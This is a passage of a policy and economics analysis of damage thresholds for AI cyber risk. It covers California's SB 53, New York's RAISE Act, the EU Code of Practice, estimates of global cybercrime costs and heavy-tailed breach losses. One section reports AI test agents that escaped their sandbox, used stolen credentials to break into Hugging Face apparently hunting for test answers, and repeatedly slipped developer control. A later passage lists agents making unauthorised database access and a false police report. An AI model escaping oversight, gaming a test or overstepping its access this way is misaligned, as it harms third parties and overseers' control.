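The clause about evading control could also bring many attacks led by people back within the definition. When someone tricks a model into ignoring its developer's rules, a prosecutor could argue that the model has evaded the developer's control. The developer would answer that the user did the evading and that the model did what its user asked.

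### What counts as property and as a single incident

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", so stolen money and wiped data should count along with broken machines. The law excludes lost equity value, so a fall in a company's share price does not count.

Lost output is harder to classify. California's courts have long separated damage to property from purely economic loss. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles could not sue the gas company in negligence for lost business alone when the leak had not injured anyone or damaged their property. A company's lawyers could use the same distinction under SB 53 to argue that a halted factory has lost income, not property. If lost output made up more than 60% of the $2.5 billion cost of the Jaguar Land Rover hack, the rest would be less than $1 billion.

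The state could reply that a company locked out of its own data has lost property for as long as the lockout lasts, and that the output it forgoes is a fair measure of the loss. This argument seems at least as persuasive, because the definition includes intangible property and doesn't require physical damage. Until a court decides, developers could leave out business interruption, but counting it is more cautious.

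SB 53 does not define "incident" either. Insurers have disputed what counts as one event for decades, because many policies pay out, or subtract a deductible, once per event. A California appeal court held in 1996 that hundreds of thefts of diesel fuel could count as one loss if they belonged to one organised scheme. But that policy expressly grouped claims with a common cause, and SB 53 has no such clause. The word "single" suggests that legislators wanted to prevent separate losses from being combined in this way.

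A practical argument for the restriction is that investigators can often trace one large attack to the model behind it, whereas nobody can say with much confidence what share of a year's fraud happened because of one company's product. But the restriction also excludes most cumulative harm. A model that added $5 billion a year in small thefts would not legally pose a catastrophic risk unless the thefts had enough in common to count as one incident.

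### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite parts of it, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act defined "critical harm" as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The amendments replaced this term with "catastrophic risk", lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and required the harm to come from a single incident, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that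 New York and California now use the same definition. The amended law therefore shares the California law's exclusion for human attackers and its uncertainty about lost output.

California and New York use the same definition, which makes compliance simpler for companies covered by both laws. The match is weak evidence that $1 billion is the right amount, because New York copied California's definition. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring both the New York and Illinois laws.

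### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code names four such risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess. One is that a model enables "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure.

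A model can contribute to this risk by helping people mount attacks they otherwise could not, or by increasing the damage that capable attackers do. The European definition therefore focuses on human attackers. The Code does not limit the harm to a single incident or to property.

The EU code also does not say how large "large-scale" is. Signatories have to define their own levels of risk, preferably in terms of model capabilities, and justify which levels they treat as acceptable. California sets the amount at $1 billion and leaves companies to find the corresponding capability, whereas companies under the EU code also have to choose the amount, if they use one at all. The word "sophisticated" also excludes crude attacks, even though a model that sends convincing fraudulent messages to a hundred million people may do more economic damage than one that helps with a few brilliant intrusions.

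### Three test cases

Three hypothetical attacks show how much these differences matter. In the first, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) stops a group of companies from working for a month. They lose $2 billion in output but recover all their data. In the second, thieves steal $100,000 from each of 20,000 small businesses, for a total that is also $2 billion. In the third, a worm wipes computers around the world and causes $10 billion in losses.

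| Attack | SB 53 and RAISE Act, if people carry it out with AI help | SB 53 and RAISE Act, if a model acts alone | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion ransomware outage | Probably not covered | Disputed: lost output may not be property | Probably covered |
| 20,000 thefts of $100,000 | Probably not covered | Disputed: probably not a single incident | Disputed: large in total, but perhaps not sophisticated |
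| $10 billion worm | Probably not covered | Covered, if property damage exceeds $1 billion | Covered |

The thefts pose the opposite problem from the outage. Stolen money is plainly lost property, and SB 53 specifically includes theft by a model, but each theft is only one ten-thousandth of the limit, so the state would have to show that all 20,000 were one incident. That would be easier to show if the model had stolen everything in one weekend through one flaw in a payment system than if it had tricked each owner separately over a year, even though the economic damage would be the same.

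The worm is the easiest to classify because it has one origin and destroys data. Even if 85% of the $10 billion were lost business, the remaining $1.5 billion would exceed the limit. But the model must have acted alone. The worm was the most expensive of the three attacks, yet it would probably fall outside both state laws if a model had only helped to write it and a person had released it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

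An attack in July 2026 tested California's law. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of experimental models when the AI agents running on them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for answers to the test.

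This closely resembles the kind of attack SB 53 describes, since the models acted without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far below $1 billion. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, to which the $1 billion threshold applies. Two others, theft of or tampering with a model's files and loss of control of a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. California's legislators narrowed the reporting requirement for hacking incidents to cases of physical harm during negotiations over the bill (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

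The legal research group LawAI concluded that none of these three categories applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". It excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. However, LawAI considered it far from clear that the break-in met the category's other conditions.

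LawAI also criticised applying the $1 billion limit to reports, which cost little to file, and the criticism seems right. A high limit is reasonable for deciding which dangers a company must plan for, because planning for every small harm would be costly. But the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describe reports as a way for the government to monitor advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. Reports of accidents that cause little damage help with this, and analysts would also need them to estimate how often a billion-dollar accident might happen.

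The EU's rules are more demanding. The Code asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, however small the loss, although a company could dispute whether this duty covers an experimental model it has not yet offered in Europe. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

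### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older and broader laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither law requires a minimum amount of damage, so the $1 billion limit does not apply to these claims.

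Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that its tests were secure. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. A company spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in.

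The complaint's opening pages put no dollar amount on the damage. They describe unauthorised access to several organisations' systems, but place most emphasis on the claim that a future loss of control could endanger almost anything connected to the internet. Bonta also objects that governments and businesses should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. That cost is defence spending, which the formula for expected damage leaves out.

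The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The penalties would depend on how many violations the court found, not on how much damage the agents did. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted misleading statements instead, as California courts did in a case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants, where the penalty came to $302 million.

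Four days before Bonta, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A false police report may do serious harm while causing almost no property damage, and a dollar threshold would not capture that harm.

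## What cybercrime costs the world in a year

Whether a 10% increase in cybercrime would cross a damage limit depends on how much cybercrime already costs. The increase would add $1 billion a year if the current annual cost is $10 billion, and $1 trillion if it is $10 trillion.

Published estimates of baseline damage range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. In March 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published an attempt to narrow that range. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates, 20 of which they derived from other people's data, and settled on about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They show their working, so readers can see how much of the total is measurement and how much is guesswork.

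### Why published totals differ

To estimate the annual cost of cybercrime, one would ideally multiply the number of potential victims of each kind of crime by the share who suffer it in a year and by their average loss, then add up the results. A census or business register supplies the number of potential victims. The share who suffer a crime and their average loss are much harder to measure, because many victims never report a crime and those who do may not know what it cost them.

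Analysts also disagree about what to include. A narrow definition of cybercrime covers only attacks on computers and data, while a broader one adds older crimes that criminals now commit online, mainly fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues use the broader definition, partly because criminals often commit fraud with personal data from earlier break-ins. Other estimates cover only one part of the problem. For example, the United Nations estimated that criminal networks running online fraud take in $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion a year, but it based this on the workforce of scam centres in ten Southeast Asian countries, so the figure excludes ransomware gangs elsewhere.

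The most widely quoted totals come from companies with a commercial interest in cybersecurity. The security company eSentire publicised a projection by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures that cybercrime would cost $9.5 trillion in 2024, nearly a tenth of the world's economic output. Lukosiute and colleagues found no published method behind the projection, and they note that security vendors gain publicity from large numbers. The projection could still be right, but it makes a poor baseline because an analyst who wanted to add lost output or remove defence spending could not tell whether the total already included them.

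RAND published its methods in a 2018 report, *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk*, but people often misread the results. The report's three models estimate what attackers could destroy or steal, not what they actually do in a year.

| RAND model | Main data | Direct costs | Total costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | About 50 Dutch companies | $275 billion | $799 billion |
| Model 2 | Financial filings of 4,447 listed companies | $3.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion |
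| Model 3 | About 900 recorded incidents, 2005–2015 | $6.6 trillion | $22.5 trillion |

In Models 1 and 2, RAND estimated the value exposed to attack in each sector of the economy and the fraction that an attack would destroy, then added the knock-on losses in other sectors. Neither model includes the probability that an attack happens. This is like adding up the damage a flood would do to every house on a flood plain and calling it the annual cost of flooding. Model 2 gives a much larger total than Model 1 because it treats all of a company's assets as exposed. RAND's own example of such an asset is a cornfield.

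For Model 3, RAND calculated the share of revenue that each victim lost in a recorded incident and applied these shares to the output of whole sectors. This assumes every company suffers such an incident, although the database mostly contains unusually costly ones. The resulting estimate of $22.5 trillion is about 22% of world output. Lukosiute and colleagues have "very low confidence" in all three models as measures of actual losses, but they point out that RAND was not trying to measure actual losses.

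### Complaints to the FBI

Victims reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, up 26% on the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for 85% of the losses. The number of complaints rose more slowly, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, as reported in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. IC3 lists investment scams as the largest source of losses, at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, at $3 billion, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment.

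These data have two obvious gaps: most complaints come from Americans, and most victims never complain. Lukosiute and colleagues corrected for both in a simple calculation using the 2024 total of $16.6 billion. They multiplied by 10, because a former head of IC3 had said that only 10% to 12% of victims report, and then by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to American GDP:

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 ≈ $631 billion

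The multiplier of 10 is probably too high because it assumes that victims who don't report lose as much on average as those who do. Someone who has lost $200,000 has more reason to contact the FBI than someone who has lost $50. If victims reported 90% of losses, the world total would be about $70 billion. The 2025 complaints give a total of about $790 billion with the multiplier of 10, and about $90 billion if 90% of losses were reported.

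The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, used a multiplier in between, estimating that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, about seven times what they reported (beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026)). Multiplying that by GovAI's ratio of 3.8 gives about $560 billion worldwide. This does not independently support a total near $500 billion, because it starts from the same complaints.

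IC3 mostly records money that passed from victim to criminal, so it misses much of the damage from attacks that stop a business from working. In 2025, victims filed more than 3,600 ransomware complaints but reported only $32.3 million in losses. Caesars alone paid a ransom nearly half that size in 2023. According to Security Point Break (2026), the FBI says ransomware losses are often understated because many victims leave out downtime and repairs. Other losses may be overstated, since some victims get their money back. In 2025, an FBI team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal in the cases it handled.

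### Rebuilding the business estimate

Lukosiute and colleagues preferred surveys to complaint data because a random sample includes victims who never filed a complaint. Their $500 billion estimate is made up of about $200 billion in direct losses and response costs at businesses and public bodies, about $200 billion in losses to individuals, and about $100 billion in defence spending.

The business part of the estimate starts from the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which asked 2,180 businesses in late 2024 about the previous 12 months. The government warns against extrapolating the costs because the margins of error are wide. Lukosiute and colleagues extrapolated them anyway because they wanted only an order of magnitude. They labelled three of the factors as subjective assumptions.

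| Step | Factor | Running result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that noticed a breach or attack | 43% | 43% of businesses | Survey |
| Of those, businesses that suffered a harmful outcome | 16% | 6.9% of businesses | Survey |
| Mean cost of the worst incident | £8,260 | £568 per business, or about $726 | Survey |
| From the worst incident to all incidents | × 3 | About $2,180 per business | Judgement |
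| British businesses with employees | × 1.4 million | $3.0 billion | Official count |
| From private businesses to the whole economy | × 1.8 | $5.5 billion | Judgement |
| From the UK to the world | × 32 | $176 billion | Judgement |

The resulting estimate of cybercrime's annual cost worldwide is $176 billion, which Lukosiute and colleagues round up to $200 billion. Together, the three judgements multiply the survey's result by about 170.

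The multiplier of 3 is the least certain. The survey asks only what each business's worst incident cost. If the other incidents cost nothing, the multiplier should be 1 and the world total would be about $59 billion. Businesses that noticed any attacks had about 20 a year on average, and if each had cost as much as the worst, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues reasonably expect the truth to be nearer the low end, because one bad incident usually accounts for much of a victim's annual loss. But they have no data to support 3 in particular.

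The multiplier of 1.8 adds hospitals, councils and other public bodies, which the survey leaves out. Government spending equals about 44% of British GDP, so the calculation divides by the remaining 56%. This multiplier is probably too high, because a large part of that spending is pensions and benefits, which the state passes on to households, so the 44% overstates how much activity takes place in public bodies that hackers could attack. The last multiplier, 32, assumes that losses rise in proportion to GDP everywhere, but Russia and its neighbours, for instance, see less ransomware than average, probably because many ransomware gangs operate from there.

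The survey could also miss the largest losses. Fewer than 80 of the businesses that gave cost data had 250 or more employees, while a few British companies have over 100,000. Including one company that large could change the average a great deal. A single event can matter a lot to a national total. The Jaguar Land Rover hack cost an estimated $2.5 billion, only a little less than the $3.0 billion for all private businesses in Britain. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the hack's cost was lost output, which GovAI tries to exclude.

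The accounting firm KPMG estimated a much higher cost to British businesses, £14.7 billion a year, in *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), which the government commissioned. That is about six times the equivalent figure in GovAI's calculation. KPMG distrusted the survey's costs because many firms don't track what an incident costs them, so it used data mainly from publicly reported American incidents. Applying GovAI's last two multipliers to KPMG's figure would give about $1.1 trillion for businesses alone.

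That is probably too high. About 70% of KPMG's total comes from firms with fewer than ten employees, for which it assumes an average loss of about £153,000 per significant attack. In the latest survey from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 95% of firms with fewer than 50 employees that suffered a harmful outcome put the cost of their worst incident at £14,440 or less. Owners may forget some costs, but they would have to forget most of them to explain the difference.

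### What the newer British survey changes

DSIT carried out the latest survey in late 2025. The share of businesses that noticed a breach or attack was again 43%, and 19% of those suffered a harmful outcome, up from 16%. DSIT no longer publishes mean costs, the third number in GovAI's calculation, because a few very large losses can dominate the average and make it "not a robust statistical indicator".

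DSIT now publishes medians instead. The median cost of the worst incident was £0 among all businesses that noticed one, and £560 among those that suffered a harmful outcome. These medians describe a typical victim well but can't be used to calculate a total. Suppose nine out of ten businesses lose £500 each and the other loses £80,000. The median loss is £500, and multiplying it by ten gives £5,000. The actual total is £84,500, which is ten times the mean of £8,450.

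Analysts who want a total therefore need the mean, the statistic that a survey of this size measures worst. GovAI was right to use the mean, but DSIT no longer considers it reliable enough to publish, which should lower confidence in the $200 billion estimate. The British statistics regulator had separately criticised how DSIT presents uncertainty. Its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) recommended that DSIT state margins of error plainly.

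### Checking the estimate for individuals

To estimate losses to individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues used a 2020 survey in which Breen, Herley and Redmiles asked roughly 10,000 American adults about six kinds of cybercrime, including bank and card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. Multiplying each crime's frequency by its mean loss and adding the results gives about $49 per adult per year, of which bank and card fraud accounts for $38. Only 1.1% of respondents, or roughly 110 people, had lost money to bank and card fraud, so more than three-quarters of the global estimate for individuals depends on what those people remembered losing.

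The next steps adjust for inflation since 2020, for crimes the survey did not ask about, for the number of American adults and for the rest of the world:

$49 × 1.25 ÷ coverage × 267 million × 3.8

Coverage is the share of all cybercrime against individuals that the six crimes represent. GovAI's report gives inconsistent values for it. Its table of inputs lists coverage as 14%, but the formula in the same table divides by 30%.

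| Coverage | Losses to individuals | Total with businesses and defence |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the formula | About $207 billion | About $510 billion |
| 14%, as in the list of inputs | About $444 billion | About $740 billion |
| Printed result | $240 billion | About $540 billion |

Neither percentage produces the printed $240 billion, which would need coverage of about 26%. The headline figure of $200 billion fits coverage of 30%. But Lukosiute and colleagues also write that coverage fell from 30% in 2019 to 14% in 2024 as other crimes grew. If that is right, 14% is the better figure to use with 2024 prices, and the central estimate for all cybercrime would be nearly 50% higher, though still inside the 90% interval.

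Another problem is that the 30% is a share of incidents, so dividing by it assumes that the missing crimes cost as much per victim as the six in the survey. Investment scams, which the survey did not ask about, made up 7% of complaints to the FBI in 2025 but 41% of losses. Measuring coverage by losses instead would therefore lower it and raise the estimated total. But that total could be too high, because card fraud dominates the survey and people usually report it to their bank, so little of it appears in the FBI's data.

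Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. According to *Tracking the unseen*, by Doyle and Moschetta, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimates that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. This almost exactly matches the result with 14% coverage, but two rough estimates can agree by chance. Lukosiute and colleagues also tried to estimate scammers' earnings, which should roughly equal victims' losses. Using reports about people held in scam compounds and forced to defraud strangers, they guess that these workers bring in $35 billion to $111 billion a year. Nobody knows what share of the world's scammers work in these compounds, so this range doesn't rule out either $207 billion or $444 billion.

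The estimate for defence is simpler but just as rough. Three market research firms put global spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as a midpoint. Some of this pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes, so they assumed that half was for prevention and counted $100 billion.

### How much uplift would cross a damage limit

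The percentage increase needed to reach a limit is the limit divided by baseline damage. The table lists this percentage for the central estimate and for both ends of the interval. Lukosiute and colleagues calculated the first three results in the middle column.

| Added damage per year | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
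| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $200 billion | 200% | 40% | 20% |

Lukosiute and colleagues treat $100 billion as the limit that leading AI companies have used. The last row fits OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" better. At the central estimate, AI would have to increase cybercrime by 40% to reach the limit in that row, compared with 20% to reach $100 billion.

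Uncertainty about the baseline matters much more for high limits than for low ones. Depending on the baseline, AI would have to double the world's yearly cybercrime losses to reach a limit of $100 billion, or increase them by only a tenth. A developer might well consider the first implausible and the second likely. A limit of $1 billion requires an increase of at most 1% under either baseline. Even software unrelated to hacking, such as a better translation tool, might help scammers that much. A $1 billion limit on yearly losses would therefore catch so many products that it would hardly distinguish dangerous AI models from ordinary ones. California's $1 billion limit avoids this problem by applying to single incidents.

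The baseline has to match the crimes the model makes easier. If a model helped only with attacks on businesses, which cost about $200 billion in GovAI's estimate, those attacks would have to increase by 50%, not 20%, to add $100 billion.

Including defence spending in the $500 billion baseline makes the required increase look smaller than it is. A 20% rise in that total assumes that organisations also spend 20% more on prevention. If their prevention spending stayed the same, losses and response costs would have to rise by 25% to add $100 billion. Leaving out most indirect losses makes the required increase look larger. If the damage limit includes lost output, the baseline should too, and a larger baseline would need a smaller percentage increase to add the same amount.

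### Why the increase would not show up in the data

Yearly cybercrime totals are too unreliable for a developer to use in deciding whether to tighten a model's safeguards after release, as Lukosiute and colleagues conclude. Between 2024 and 2025, the simple worldwide estimate from FBI complaint data rose by about $160 billion, which is more than a $100 billion limit. AI may have caused some of the increase, but so may the growth of cryptocurrency scams or a greater willingness to report, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

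Surveys have a different weakness, sampling error. DSIT does not treat the rise in harmful outcomes from 16% to 19% as a real change, because chance could explain it. Yet using 19% in GovAI's calculation raises the business figure by about $33 billion. The newer percentage comes from about 1,000 businesses that had noticed an attack. Even in a perfectly random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points either way, or one-eighth of the 19%. To detect a 2% relative rise in harmful outcomes from one year to the next, DSIT would need answers from roughly 80,000 attacked businesses in each year. Costs vary far more than yes-or-no answers, so a rise in the average loss would be even harder to detect.

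The FBI now also counts complaints that mention AI. In 2025 it received 22,364, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). Those losses are about 4% of all reported losses, but they don't show how much damage AI added. Victims often can't tell whether a message or voice came from AI, so the count misses some cases. It also includes scams that would have worked without AI. The Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion estimate for AI-enabled fraud has the same problems, since it appears to be the FBI's figure multiplied by seven, like the federation's other estimates.

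Even an exact total for a year would not reveal that year's baseline damage. AI can also raise one kind of damage while lowering another. Suppose it prevents $30 billion in losses at large banks, which can afford the best defences, but causes $40 billion in new losses at small firms and clinics that can't afford them. The total would rise by only $10 billion, far less than the harm to the small firms and clinics.

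### Tracked indicators and an expert panel

Lukosiute and colleagues propose looking for earlier evidence of AI's effect. Researchers would first choose a set of typical attacks, covering both hacking and fraud, and weight each by its share of total damage. For each attack, they would track signs that criminals were using AI and gaining from it, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, changes in how fraud operations hire, and more sophisticated attacks in security companies' data. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would periodically review this evidence, along with incidents and AI safety test results. The panel would then estimate whether AI had pushed damage past a set level, such as a 20% increase in one kind of crime.

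The weights matter because a large increase in one crime may raise total losses only slightly. Investment scams were 41% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, so a 20% rise in them would increase the total by about 8%. The same rise in business email compromise, at 14% of losses, would increase it by about 3%. These weights come from the same incomplete data as the totals, so some of the errors would carry over to the panel. But the panel could give earlier warning, since signs of criminals adopting a tool could appear months before anyone published a year's losses.

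Most of the indicators measure how much criminals use AI rather than how much harm they cause. If half of all new malicious software contained AI-written code, criminals might be causing far more damage, or they might be writing the same programs with less effort. Hiring is even harder to interpret. The UN estimates that about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia may be working in online scams under coercion. The gangs might hold fewer people while stealing more if AI did the work more cheaply, or hold more people if AI made each worker more productive. A panel that saw the number fall could not tell from that alone whether fraud was shrinking or becoming automated.

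The panel would therefore still be making a judgement, but about specific crimes, so outsiders could check it against particular cases. Its answer would be more useful if members gave their estimates as ranges and recorded what evidence would change their minds. A panel could plausibly notice a 20% rise in one kind of fraud this way, but it could not credibly detect the 0.2% rise in all cybercrime that would add $1 billion to the total cost.

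## What breach-cost datasets and insurance claims show about the size of losses

To calculate expected damage, an analyst needs the average loss from one successful attack, because the same worldwide total could come from a few disasters or millions of small thefts. Published averages differ by a factor of more than 100. The average claim at the cyber insurer Coalition was $116,000 in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), while Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) reports an average loss of $14 million. The datasets cover different victims, and a few enormous losses pull some of the averages far above what most victims lose.

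### Who is in each dataset

IBM publishes the most quoted average cost of a data breach. Its *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average at $4.99 million, based on breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, gathers the data by interviewing staff at breached organisations. The cost includes investigators, lawyers, fines, downtime and lost customers, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*.

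The researchers leave out very small and very large breaches. In the 2025 edition, each breach exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. IBM warns that the sample is not statistical, that margins of error do not apply, and that the sample probably over-represents organisations with mature security programmes. The average therefore describes medium-sized data breaches, and an analyst can't use it to estimate what a catastrophe would cost.

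IBM also reports that breaches involving AI-enabled attacks cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than breaches in general. This is weak evidence that AI makes each attack more expensive, because attackers used AI most heavily against financial and energy companies, and the average breach at a financial company cost $6.3 million whether or not the attacker used AI.

A second kind of dataset draws on public records such as lawsuits, company filings and breach notices. The largest, which Zywave took over from Advisen, contains more than 150,000 incidents, most without a dollar amount. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used only 3,792 of 132,126 Advisen events, because the others lacked a loss amount or basic facts about the company. More than a third of the usable cases were privacy violations in which someone contacted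 people or published information about them without permission, which means many of these losses have nothing to do with hacking.

Cyentia, a research firm, uses the same database as Malavasi and colleagues, so its results do not independently confirm theirs. Cyentia considers its loss figures conservative because public records often omit indirect costs. But companies probably disclose large losses more often than small ones, which would raise the average.

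Insurance claims are the third kind of data. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, nearly all American. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* starts with 69,683 American claims pooled by insurers and analyses those for which the insurer paid or set money aside to pay. Coalition reports on its own policyholders, who number more than 100,000 across five countries.

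| Source | Losses covered | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2026 | Medium-sized data breaches at 602 organisations | $4.99 million | – |
| Cyentia, 2025 | Publicly recorded losses, 2015–2024 | $14 million | $603,000 |
| Malavasi and colleagues | Malicious data breaches in the Advisen data, 2008–2020 | $24.9 million | $530,000 |
| NetDiligence, 2025 | Claims by firms with revenue under $2 billion | $264,000 | – |
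| NetDiligence, 2025 | Claims by larger firms | $10.3 million | – |
| Verizon, 2026 | American claims, 2019–2025 | At least $1 million | $83,000 |
| Coalition, 2026 | Its policyholders' claims in 2025 | $116,000 | – |

### How a few losses move the mean

Where both figures are available, the mean loss is at least 12 times the median, and in Cyentia's data it is 23 times. Verizon calculated a mean "in the seven-figure range" but withheld the exact number, partly so that language models would not spread it across social media. Verizon's median describes a typical incident, but calculating expected damage requires the mean.

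The invented example assumed 500 successful attacks a year with a loss of $200,000 each, for a total of $100 million. The $200,000 came from Romanosky's estimate of a typical incident, which also used Advisen's data and appears to be closer to a median than a mean. If it were the median, and the mean were 23 times higher, as in Cyentia's data, the same 500 attacks would cost $2.3 billion.

The mean is also unstable. NetDiligence's average for smaller firms rose from $205,000 in its previous study to $264,000. The new study included claims above $100 million, which earlier ones had excluded. Two of the eight such claims came from smaller firms, and those two, out of 8,936, raised the average by about $24,000, or 40% of the increase. Across all firms, one telecommunications company's $503.5 million claim made up about a tenth of the $4.8 billion total.

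Year-to-year changes in average claims are hard to interpret. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the insurer Chubb's average claim from American businesses with revenue of $1 billion or more doubled from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025. Chubb attributes the increase to rising costs from business interruption and litigation. But the data cover so few large companies that a few unusually bad incidents could produce a similar jump, and it's impossible to distinguish between the two explanations from the average alone.

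### The Pareto distribution

Losses like these have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. The standard model for a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (minimum loss ÷ x)^α

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses above $100 million are a tenth as common as losses above $10 million when α is 1, and about a thirtieth as common when α is 1.5.

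If losses follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the median is the minimum loss multiplied by 2^(1/α). The mean is the minimum loss multiplied by α ÷ (α − 1), if α is above 1. With a minimum loss of $1 million, an exponent of 1.5 gives a median of about $1.6 million and a mean of $3 million. Lowering the exponent to 1.1 raises the median to only about $1.9 million but raises the mean to $11 million.

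The mean loss is infinite if the exponent α is 1 or below. When α is exactly 1, losses between $10 million and $100 million are a tenth as common as losses between $1 million and $10 million but ten times as large on average, so both bands add the same amount to the mean. Every higher tenfold band adds that amount again, so the sum has no limit. When α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before it.

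Real losses have a ceiling because no attack can destroy more than the world owns. When a loss distribution has an infinite mean, the average in practice depends on where the analyst sets that ceiling. The table shows a Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of $1 million under two different ceilings. Losses above a ceiling are counted as equal to it.

| Tail exponent | Median | Mean, ceiling of $1 billion | Mean, ceiling of $100 billion | Mean, no ceiling |
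|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $2.9 million | $3.0 million | $3 million |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $6.0 million | $7.8 million | $11 million |
| 0.65 | $2.9 million | $30 million | $159 million | Infinite |

With a tail exponent of 1.5, the assumed maximum loss has little effect on the mean. With an exponent of 0.65, raising that maximum from $1 billion to $100 billion multiplies the mean by more than five, although only about one loss in 90 exceeds $1 billion.

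### What studies estimate for the exponent

The exponent for cyber losses appears to be below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 from studies by Eling and Wirfs and by Eling and Schnell. Other kinds of loss can be almost as extreme. The same paper gives about 0.9 for one French insurer's marine losses and about 1 for some Belgian fire losses, and *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) gives about 0.7 for some windstorms.

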